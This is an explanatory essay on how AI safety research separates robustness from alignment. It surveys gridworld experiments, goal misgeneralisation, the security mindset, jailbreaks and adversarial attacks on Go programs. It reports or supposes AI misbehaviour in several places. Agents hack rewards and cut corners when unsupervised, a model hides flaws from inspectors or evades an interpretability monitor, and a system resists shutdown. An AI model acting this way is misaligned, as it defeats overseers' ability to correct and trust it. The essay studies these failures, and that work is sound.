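# Robustness and alignment in AI risk research, and which security methods still work on more capable systems

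## What do robustness research and alignment research each try to achieve?

Technical research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) has two overlapping aims that have long had separate names. Robustness means that a system behaves as intended under unfamiliar or hostile inputs and conditions, while alignment means that it pursues what its developers or users want. Many robustness tools are older than modern AI and come from computer security and the mathematical checking of software. If the two aims really differ, tools that serve one may do little for the other. It is also an open question which tools will keep working on systems more capable and harder to understand than today's.

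Two robot vacuum cleaners can illustrate the difference. Suppose the first works well in the flats where its makers trained it, then drives off the top step in the first house with a staircase. Its makers rewarded it for clean floors, which is what they wanted, but the house was unlike anything in its training. The makers of the second cleaner reward it for the amount of dirt it picks up. If it can also empty its own dust container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and collect it again, as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark point out in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Practice in houses with stairs would help the first machine. The second is already highly competent at the wrong task, so any further practice would only make it dump and collect the dirt faster.

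The first cleaner met a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Robustness research also deals with adversarial inputs, which someone has chosen to make a system fail. One example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce text its developer trained it to refuse. The second cleaner had a faulty specification. A specification states what a system should do, and can be a rule, a reward, a set of examples or a formula. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what the designers intended.

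### A reward the agent receives and a score it never sees

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) made the contrast between robustness and alignment precise enough to test. The paper, from Google's AI company DeepMind, deals with reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Each test environment is a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent moves one cell at a time for at most 100 steps and by default loses a point per step, which favours finishing early.

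Every environment has two functions that each assign a number to an action in a given state. The agent receives the reward R and learns from it. The performance function R\* scores the same behaviour by what the designers want, and the agent never observes it. If R = R\*, Leike and colleagues call the environment a robustness problem, because the agent has the right objective but the conditions make it hard to achieve. If R and R\* differ, they call it a specification problem. These labels describe the task rather than the agent, so the same learning algorithm can face both kinds of problem.

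Leike and colleagues' boat race is a specification problem. The designers want the agent to sail clockwise around a track, and R\* measures its net clockwise motion. The reward R gives 3 points whenever the agent enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, so an agent can repeatedly step onto an arrow tile and back off. Each repetition loses 2 points for the two steps and gains 3, which adds up to about 50 points over a full episode. Sailing proper laps scores no more than that, and the agent that moves back and forth makes no progress around the track. They trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both collected high reward by moving back and forth.

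In the lava world, by contrast, R and R\* are identical. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal on the far side of a lava lake. The bridge across the lake is always in the same place in training, but one cell higher or lower in the test. A successful crossing would score a little below 50, and an agent that bumps into a wall for the whole episode scores −100. Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5, and in some runs the agent went straight at the lava. Robustness in this sense is always relative to what the training contained. Training on many different lava layouts would probably have prevented these failures, but, as Leike and colleagues note, the test layout would then no longer be much of a surprise.

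Two of the other environments come closer to what worries researchers about advanced systems. In the first, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present, while R\* subtracts the 30 points every time. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. This is a specification problem because the agent's reward differs from R\*. In the second, an opponent predicts which of two boxes the agent will open and puts the reward in the other one. The reward function is correct here and the difficulty comes from an adversary, so it counts as a robustness problem.

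Leike and colleagues judge an agent by a function it cannot see, which may seem unfair. They accept that this breaks the usual rules of reinforcement learning, but say they did it on purpose because designers of real systems often fail to write down everything they care about. They also suggest that safety research should give specification higher priority than robustness. An agent that becomes more robust gathers more reward, so training already pushes in that direction, whereas a faulty reward gives an agent no incentive to correct it. The lava result shows a limit to this argument. The agent always had an incentive to cross safely, but that incentive acts through training, and training did not include the shifted bridge.

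The networks in these experiments were tiny by present standards, but *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) has since repeated the experiments with language models, including GPT-5-mini, which also hacked the boat race reward. A more robust boat agent would still hack the reward by shuffling on its tile, and would do so more reliably. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that robustness is often necessary for safety but not sufficient.

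### Ten years of dividing up the field

The gridworlds were one of several attempts to classify the problems, and each drew the boundaries differently. Russell and colleagues drew up their list with help from people at a 2015 conference, and it became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Its four headings are verification, validity, security and control. Verification is about whether the builders built the system correctly, and validity is about whether it was the right system to build. Security concerns manipulation by unauthorised parties, and control concerns whether people can still correct a system once it is running. They call all four "robustness research". Alignment is not a heading, but Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, date the phrase "AI alignment" only to around 2016.

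The heading of validity, though, already includes the later distinction between robustness and alignment. Russell and colleagues explain that a proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even with such a proof, the system can fail in two ways. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, as with a cleaner whose makers assumed there were no stairs. Or the system may satisfy ψ when ψ is the wrong requirement, as with the recycled dirt. No proof can rule out the second kind of failure, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check ψ against.

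In 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers settled on three headings: specification, robustness and assurance. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three. Specification concerns whether a system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions, and robustness concerns whether it stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. The third, assurance, concerns whether human operators can analyse and understand the system, and so whether they could tell if specification or robustness had failed.

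*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) treats alignment as one of four research areas and defines it as building models that represent and safely optimise human values that are hard to specify. The other three are robustness, monitoring and external safety (later called "systemic safety"), which uses machine learning against risks to how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks. Robustness in the paper covers both adversaries and rare events. For example, a self-driving car should handle stop signs that are tilted or half hidden, and ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. The paper also counts it as a robustness failure when a digital assistant that can competently book a flight books it to the wrong destination, which others would call an alignment failure.

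*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts on most mental tasks. It divides the field differently, by the source of the harm. In misuse, the user means harm. In misalignment, the AI system causes harm that it knows its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system lacks that knowledge, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, so that even an instinctive bias from training can count. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. The plan leaves out mistakes because Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to handle them about as well as it handles human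 error.

### Two terms without settled meanings

Research groups also define robustness and alignment differently. In their survey *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) treat robustness as one of four objectives of alignment, along with interpretability, controllability and ethicality. On their account, a chatbot that complies with a jailbreak is to that extent misaligned, because an aligned model should refuse harmful requests even under pressure.

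*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, gives alignment and robustness separate but similar definitions. It notes that common definitions of alignment mention a system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. Scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, so in practice much research uses a narrower definition of alignment, which is ensuring that AI behaves as intended. Robust systems are those that keep behaving as intended under a broad range of circumstances, so the two definitions differ only in the range of circumstances they cover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the emphasis on behaviour. Researchers can measure whether a system meets the narrower definition of alignment, but a system that behaves well in every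 test for the wrong reasons counts as aligned until it misbehaves.

Jha and colleagues argue that such differences change what people should work on. In one usage, a system is aligned if it reliably does the task it has been given, so the lava agent is misaligned. In another, which comes from worries about AI systems taking control from people, a system is misaligned only if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world, so the lava agent is merely incompetent. A third usage counts a system as misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Researchers with this social concern often fear harm from incompetence, such as a model repeating misinformation from its training data, while those who worry about a takeover fear harm from "misdirected competence". People who fear incompetence therefore see making language models state fewer falsehoods as progress, while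 people who fear a takeover may object that it makes a potentially hostile system more capable. This conceptual argument doesn't show how often the two goals conflict in practice, but it explains why researchers can agree on a result and disagree on whether it is good news. Some people doubt that safety should be treated as a separate field. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind compared making AI robust to keeping a bridge standing, which is a basic part of a bridge-builder's job.

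### The methods

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is a search for inputs on which a model fails. Adversarial training also trains the model on those inputs.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. Russell and colleagues give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has been proven to match its formal specification. One technique for neural networks is bound propagation, which starts with ranges for a network's inputs and computes guaranteed ranges for its outputs, layer by layer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a more ambitious goal, a proof about an AI system's effects on the outside world, which requires a mathematical model of the world and a specification of which effects are acceptable.

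Security engineering means designing systems so that they stay safe when parts fail or come under attack. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how this differs from preventing accidents. An attacker may be able to trigger a one-in-a-million fault every time, so security engineers plan for the worst case and rely little on average failure rates. They also try to minimize the trusted base, which is the set of components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Shah and colleagues apply this thinking by treating the model itself as an untrusted insider and using monitoring and access controls to limit the harm it could do if its alignment training had failed.

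Information security, or infosec, protects computers and data from unauthorised use. For AI developers, that data includes model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. AI agents, in the current sense, are models with tools that let them act, for example by running code or sending messages. They have added a newer problem called prompt injection, in which text hidden in material that an agent reads redirects it from its user's task.

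Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour in terms of its internal computation. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, counts 11 papers on explaining models in 2026, up from two in 2025, and attributes the revival to methods that probe a model's internals instead of producing an explanation afterwards. Ji and colleagues see a particular use for such tools because behavioural tests can mislead if a system is dishonest or hiding its goals, and examining its internals might reveal the deception.

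## Are robustness and alignment one problem or two?

In the summer of 2019, two researchers gave different answers to this question on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's team on safe and robust machine learning, held that robustness, alignment and ordinary machine learning share one core problem (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*). Two months later Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, agreed with much of what Kohli had said, but thought that the most dangerous kind of failure was a different one and that people should be more selective about which research they do.

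### Kohli: one problem, consistency with a specification

Kohli describes machine learning as a translation service. People supply a specification, such as a set of examples, and training turns it into a system that is supposed to have the specified properties. The specification is always partial. Ten labelled photographs specify the right answers only for those ten, and the system may have learned what its makers intended or just memorised the answers. Kohli considers this problem much the same whether a classifier mistakes a slightly altered picture of a school bus for an ostrich or a powerful AI has values that differ from those of its makers. People working on present systems tend to call the goal "specification consistency", and people working on future ones call it "value alignment".

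Kohli did grant that general AI differs from a system with a narrow job, which can get its instructions in a narrow language. A general AI could in principle take on any problem, and it isn't clear what language would be rich enough to tell it what to do. He expected specifying the task to be harder than checking that the system does it, since a property has to be specified before it can be verified.

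If the problem is the same everywhere, safety can hardly be a separate job. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, made the comparison with bridges, and Kohli accepted it. Kohli's own comparison was with wearing a seatbelt. Someone who drives one kilometre without a belt will almost certainly arrive unharmed, but someone who drives around the world without one is taking a different kind of risk. If the chance of a crash were one in 100,000 per kilometre, it would be about one in three over 40,000 kilometres. Kohli therefore rejected the idea that safety work is a tax on AI development, because long journeys depend on it. He also answered "absolutely" when asked whether work on capabilities generally improves safety too.

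He also took encouragement from ordinary software. Windows used to crash often, and a few decades of work on testing and verification made crashes rare. One lesson he drew was that developers should never count on a defect staying hidden, because "nature" or an adversary will expose it, and the developer suffers the consequences either way.

### Christiano: a system that understands and isn't trying

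Bensinger (2019) posted a transcript of Christiano's reply in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*. Christiano agreed that making AI systems do what people want and making them more capable are tightly linked. He thought people would more likely than not find a good solution, but put the chance of failing and losing most of the value of the future at "tens of percent".

Christiano's first disagreement was about which failures matter most. Explaining a goal to a machine is difficult, but he regards this as largely a matter of capability. A system with a perfect model of him could predict when he would be happy with its work, which would solve the communication problem. Companies need to solve this problem to sell anything, so they will work on it. He worries about later cases, in which a system understands quite well what people want but isn't trying to provide it.

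In the same interview (Wiblin and Harris 2019, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*), Christiano said he had once believed an AI would need to know exactly what humans want over the very long term. By 2019 he thought a system might only need to respect people's short-term preferences well enough for them to stay informed, stay in control and correct its course later. Those preferences are much easier to understand, but the system would still have to act on them.

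Kohli's definition also covers this case. A system that knows what people want and does something else is inconsistent with what they meant, just like the classifier that wrongly labels a picture an ostrich. But the two failures are very different to test for. The classifier's makers can search for pictures it gets wrong, and it will get them wrong whether or not anyone is looking. A system that understands its makers well could work out what they hope to see in a test and behave that way. Language models have become far better since 2019 at working out what a user means, which has eased the communication problem but does nothing by itself to solve Christiano's.

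The second disagreement was about how to choose research. Christiano distinguishes work that changes when things become possible from work that changes the trajectory, meaning where development is heading. If every part of AI research received a little more effort at once, the dangers and the remedies would all arrive earlier, and the outcome would be much the same. The average piece of AI research therefore contributes nothing to the trajectory, "almost by definition". For this reason, his undated list of funding criteria, *AI alignment topics*, includes "differential progress", which advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. He advised people who care about the long term to focus on problems that companies can leave unsolved and still make money.

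This argument assumes that speeding everything up is roughly neutral. Christiano thought it was for alignment, but Bensinger commented that he would consider it bad news. If Bensinger is right, Kohli's advice to work anywhere in machine learning looks even worse. The argument also doesn't establish which projects are better than average. Christiano considered adversarial training and verification valuable, because ordinary training does little to rule out a rare catastrophic failure in a new situation. So he and Kohli disagreed about the theory but agreed on much of the work Kohli's team was doing.

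### When the skill survives and the goal doesn't

An experiment with a simple video game shows how a failure can belong to both categories. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns the only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, but the levels otherwise varied a great deal, so agents could not succeed by memorising a route. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before. Training had rewarded "get the coin" and "go right" equally, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

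Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its capabilities in an unfamiliar situation but pursues the wrong goal. In a capability failure, the agent stops doing anything sensible. Their conference slides show a capability failure in the same game, where changing the picture's contrast corrupts what the agent sees.

To make the difference exact, they compare two explanations of a stretch of behaviour τ (a sequence of situations and actions). The "agent" explanation is that τ came from a system pursuing some reward function R, and the "device" explanation is that it came from some fixed rule d that pursues nothing. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over the possibilities, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

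P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summed over reward functions R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), summed over rules d

Under this definition, goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the agent explanation is on average more probable than the device explanation, yet the system earns little reward. The definition was tested on a small grid where an agent had learned to reach a fixed goal square. One policy walked competently to where the goal used to be, and the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that this behaviour was goal-directed. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved, and the formula gave it a probability of 0.07. The calculations quickly become intractable on anything much larger, and it is hard to say how plausible each possible goal was to begin with. The definition therefore clarifies the concept but can't be used to inspect a large model.

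By the test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, CoinRun is a robustness problem, because the reward was exactly what the designers wanted and the failure came from a distribution shift. But the agent also competently pursued something its designers didn't want, which is what most people mean by misalignment. Langosco and colleagues first called this kind of failure "objective robustness failure", then changed the name to avoid confusion with a faulty reward. An agent that hacks a faulty reward scores highly on that reward, whereas the CoinRun agent scored poorly on the reward it was trained with.

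The remedy was also a standard robustness method. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin far more reliably, and more randomness helped further. This supports Kohli, since more varied training repaired the goal. But the researchers knew to separate the coin from its usual location because they had paired the two on purpose. CoinRun's levels already varied in other ways. A maze experiment was less encouraging. The agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training, and it learned to head for the corner. It kept doing so even when the researchers scattered the cheese around that area in training, and relied on location until the area was quite large.

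The goal of such an agent is also not always obvious. The training method used two components, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how promising a situation is. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, where the coin had always been. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An actor with the same goal as the critic would have stopped at the wall, but this one went through in all 114 cases where it reached it. Neither component had learned to value the coin properly, and they had learned different substitutes for it.

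These were small networks trained from scratch on one game, so we can't infer much about today's language models from their particular errors. But the ambiguity behind those errors doesn't depend on the size of the network. Whenever two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the reward can't determine which one the system learns.

### Two kinds of robustness

Two years before these experiments, Vladimir Mikulik's note *2-D Robustness* (2019) proposed two axes for robustness, one for whether a system's capabilities carry over to unfamiliar conditions and one for whether its alignment does. People usually treat robustness as a single quantity, the drop in performance when conditions change, so more of it is always better. On Mikulik's account, more robust capabilities can make the outcome worse, because a system with the wrong goal in a new situation does less damage if its capabilities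 also fail. A CoinRun agent that fell into the first pit would just play badly, but a powerful system that competently pursued the wrong goal might resist attempts to shut it down.

Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes separately. One reader asked for an example of a capability failure that could not equally be a failure of the objective. Someone suggested a classifier that mislabels an altered picture of a panda, but the reader replied that if the objective is to classify pandas accurately, the classifier has failed at that objective. A better example came from robotics. A robot that plans by searching for good movements may do badly in a new place because the search is too hard, even though its designers wrote the reward by hand and it hasn't changed. A sceptic can still assume the robot acted perfectly and infer some strange goal that its behaviour would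 have served. Separating what a system can do from what it is trying to do therefore requires some assumption beyond its observed behaviour.

One commenter replied that people make such assumptions successfully all the time. They can usually tell a clumsy colleague from a disloyal one, and researchers can check whether a model fails through inability by retraining it slightly or changing its instructions. The same commenter expected capability failures to go away as systems grow and alignment failures to get worse, so telling the two apart would show where effort is needed. That seems to me the best reason to keep two words for what Kohli defines as one problem.

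### The jailbroken chatbot

Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Suppose a chatbot refuses a plainly worded request for help with a fraud, but complies when someone puts the same request inside an odd story. One can call this a robustness failure, because the developer trained the model to refuse and the refusal doesn't extend to wording unlike the training examples. One can also compare it with CoinRun, because the model still understands the disguised request and answers it competently, and only the refusal fails. The model may have learned something closer to "refuse requests that look like these" than to "don't help with fraud", which is a difference in goals. Shah and colleagues would instead classify the case as misuse, since the user means harm.

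If training on more varied requests makes the model refuse the disguised one, that doesn't show that the robustness description is right, because more varied training also repaired the goal in CoinRun. A developer who only wants to stop the fraud may not need to decide between the two descriptions, but predicting what the model will do when it is acting alone, with no attacker present, requires knowing whether it learned to avoid fraud or only to avoid certain phrases.

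### Are alignment problems security problems?

*Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* (2023) reports that Christiano, in his 2016 essay *Security and Alignment*, suggested that every alignment problem is also a security problem, and vice versa. One reason was that an AI system deployed in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that hold up against adversaries. The other was that if advanced AI could fail badly by itself, an attacker will probably cause that failure first.

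Suppose a company's purchasing agent has a flaw that makes it approve any invoice in a certain unusual format. Ordinary business might take ten years to produce such an invoice, but a fraudster who learns of the flaw will send one the same day. On this view, attackers show the field problems it would otherwise meet later, while systems are still weak enough for the damage to be limited. This may not work for every failure, because attackers can only cause failures that they can think of and have some reason to want. If a system would misbehave only in circumstances that neither its makers nor its attackers can imagine or reproduce, nobody will demonstrate the problem in advance.

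In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini presented his own field as "a cautionary tale" about where his audience might be in ten years. In a discussion thread titled *control and security*, a participant told Christiano that he knew of only two ways to secure a computer system, proving it secure and finding its weaknesses before the adversary does. The participant added that the second can't be relied on against an adversary even slightly smarter than the defenders. Christiano answered that adversarial training was the only live contender.

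### The security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, make a more general argument. They think that people who design advanced AI should reason as cryptographers do, by assuming that a new scheme is broken and looking for the break. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, which Yudkowsky wrote, explains why this is harder than ordinary engineering by comparing the logical form of the two tasks. A bridge builder needs to show that

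there exists a design such that the bridge stays up.

A cryptographer needs to show that

there exists a design such that, for every attack an opponent can find, the attack fails.

The added "for every" makes success harder to achieve and to recognise, because a scheme that has survived all attacks so far may fail against the next one. Yudkowsky argues that the same "for every" appears when people give a powerful AI something to maximise, even if nobody is attacking. Predicting that the AI will choose a certain outcome means claiming that every other outcome it could bring about scores lower.

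The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed, for example, that a machine motivated to improve the compression of its sensory data would do science and create art. Both do make data easier to compress, but a machine could do far better by building devices that encrypt endless streams of zeros and then reveal the key, since data that had looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing. This failure can happen without an adversary, because the machine searches for high scores and Schmidhuber stopped looking after finding two attractive ways to get them.

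MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* uses the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. MIRI's Nate Soares has compared such cases to a program with a dozen flaws that are minor in normal use, but that an intelligent attacker may find and chain together. A strong search for ways to achieve an objective can also reach situations that would never arise by accident, which are the ones the designer has thought about least.

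Ben Pace's post *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) applies this to the claim that better understanding of AI systems is always good for safety. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, had defended that claim by arguing that people build working things by understanding how the parts fit together. Pace answers that this holds for bridges because a badly built bridge just falls down. An AI that isn't quite what its makers wanted may be more like a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from inspectors, and waits until it can bring the whole structure down at once.

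His other example is a prison where inmates do maintenance work. When the guards start watching office block 17, they can reward good work and punish plotting there. The work improves, but any inmates planning a tunnel move it to block 18. Similarly, a tool that shows part of what a model is computing could make the model more useful without making it safer, if harmful computation can move to a part the tool doesn't cover. Shah added that developers who use such a tool during training might select for models whose harmful computation it misses. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training keeps whatever passes the tool's checks.

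### Does training produce an opponent?

The prison example assumes inmates who want to escape, and Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that this is the point in dispute. He argued that security is a special discipline because it involves an adversary who reasons about the defenses, whereas training is governed by mathematical laws. If developers had already created a misaligned AI, they would face an adversary and the security mindset would be appropriate. Before that, their task is to find training methods that don't produce one. Pope thought large pretrained models had brought enormous progress on this task because they already interpret people's instructions well. There has been progress, but the language models that hacked the boat race reward in 2026 were also large pretrained models.

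Pope also doubted that machine learning is as fragile as the analogies suggest. A rocket explodes if someone doubles its fuel tanks at random, while a neural network usually works fine with twice the data or twice the size. Defenders of the security mindset reply that their concern is what a system is aimed at, not whether it runs. They also say that the mindset follows from earlier arguments that many goals give a system reason to seek power, and that a system can understand what people want without caring about it. Anyone who rejects those arguments has little reason to accept the comparison with cryptography.

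But part of the worry survives Pope's objection. Many alignment proposals use a helper model to judge or supervise the main one. The research group FAR.AI pointed out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the helper's "adversary" could be a fairly simple process such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to improve its score. If the helper gives high marks to some bad answers, training pushes the main model towards those answers, even if the main model has no aims of its own. Alignment methods that rely on helpers therefore depend on robustness in the ordinary sense, whichever side is right about whether models will scheme.

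Yudkowsky himself advises against building an AI that is a real opponent. Arbital grants that if everything goes right the AI should not be an adversary, and holds that no obtainable security would stop a superintelligence from getting what it wants. It proposes testing a design by asking whether the AI would do harm if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. If it would, the design has a bug, even if the AI is currently too weak for the bug to matter.

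Shah said something similar in reply to Pace. He would rather build systems that try to do what people want and, if that failed, keep them from becoming too powerful or not build them. Securing a hostile and much more capable system should be the last resort. He disagrees with MIRI mostly about how hard it is to avoid building a hostile system. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained that its researchers think this is the difficult part, because any strong search tends towards extreme results. Shah expected future systems to be less single-minded than that. A system that is unsure of its goal has reason to avoid extreme outcomes, since each is good for only a few of the goals it might have, and systems that learn from people would probably pick up some of their caution. He also hoped that smaller failures would come first and show researchers what they had overlooked. All of this assumed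 that AI would improve gradually, and he said he would be much less optimistic if he became convinced of a sudden jump.

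## Do AI systems become more robust as they become more capable?

Greater capability reliably improves an AI system's average performance and often helps with natural distribution shift, but it does much less against a determined attacker unless developers also train for that. Suppose a company replaces its spam filter with a much larger model. The new filter may sort everyday mail more accurately and cope better with a scam that became common only after its training. It may also hold out longer against a spammer who keeps rewriting a message until it gets through, but that improvement is likely to be smaller. One reader of Mikulik's note expected capability failures to go away as systems grow. If they all did, developers could solve many robustness problems by waiting for more capable systems, but failures caused by attackers will probably also require specific training.

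Few people dispute that average performance has improved. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since late 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), performance in some areas doubles every eight months. Models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024, and half the time by the time the report was published.

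### Which safety scores simply track ability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined which safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) improve as models become more capable. The title is their word for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They took 26 chat models and 12 ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each test. After rescaling the columns to the same average and spread, they looked for the weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most. Statisticians call these weights the first principal component, PC₁. A model's capability score is its row of the table multiplied by the weights:

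capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation between the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse. The average correlation between capability tests is 67.5%, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation to capability adds little to what those tests already show. For image classifiers, the capability score was accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

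| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Photographs that happen to be hard to classify (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Language questions written to fool older models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and similar changes (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks written by a language model | −42.8% |
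| Classifying images that an attacker has subtly altered | −41.8% |

The photographs in the top row are hard by accident, and better classifiers almost always handle them better. People wrote ANLI's questions to trick the best language models of the time, but for a newer model they are just an ordinary hard test. However, more capable models weren't reliably better at resisting jailbreaks or deliberately altered images.

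The negative correlations don't show that capability makes models easier to attack. With 26 models, a correlation of −31% could easily be due to chance. The last row covers 63 image models that had all been adversarially trained, so it only compares defended models with each other. The chat models are also old, and Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest, is far behind current systems.

Ren and colleagues ran the same analysis on benchmarks for alignment. MT-Bench, which scores how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability, and a test of whether models know everyday moral norms had 82.2%. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's opinion back, had −66.8%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. They concluded that around half of safety benchmarks mostly measure capability, and that researchers should work on problems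 that scaling won't fix. This is close to Christiano's argument for differential progress. Ren and colleagues also call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research, but the correlations don't support so broad a claim. If MT-Bench mostly measures capability, it is a poor test of alignment, but a better test might still measure alignment separately from capability.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

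The board game Go is a good test of whether capability alone can defeat attackers. Programs play far better than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs are trained specifically to beat an opponent. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in "visits", and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

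*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent won 97% of games against a superhuman version after using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, according to *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*. It loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo because KataGo badly misevaluates certain large, ring-shaped groups of stones. More search didn't remove the weakness, and the opponent could still win even when KataGo used ten million visits per move. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

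*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun using the simplest one in December 2022, by starting a small fraction of training games from positions like those in the attack. The new KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But retraining that attacker against it raised the attacker's win rate to 92% and took only 8% as much compute as the defence. A separate attacker exploited an unrelated weakness and won 91% of games when KataGo had 512 visits. After the developer added examples of the new attacks to the training, another attacker won 56% of games against the resulting version, even at 65,536 visits.

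The second defence made attacks harder but did not prevent them. The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but the attacker from the last round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, using 26% of the compute used to train the defender. A new attacker from outside the nine rounds, using less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

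The third defence used a different type of neural network, in case the standard design couldn't recognise large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program on a vision transformer, an architecture that compares distant parts of the board directly. The program lost 78% of games to an adapted attacker.

Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks to train on used 18 times as much compute as the defence did. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself and so rarely meets strange positions. If so, the problem may be smaller for systems with more varied training than the Go results suggest. The results still show that a system can be superhuman on average and make mistakes that a novice could learn to avoid. In 2023, researchers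 at FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved later, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved.

### What attackers and defenders pay

Language models learn from far more varied material than Go programs. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how their size affects their robustness. The study tested two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters (weights). Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. Automatic attacks added a short string of text to the input, and an attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The study excluded questions that the model got wrong without an attack, so that lack of ability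 would not count as lack of robustness.

For models that weren't trained to resist attacks, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which compares three sizes of Qwen2.5 under jailbreaks, also fits the view that size alone doesn't consistently help. By contrast, giving attackers more compute steadily increased their success against every model.

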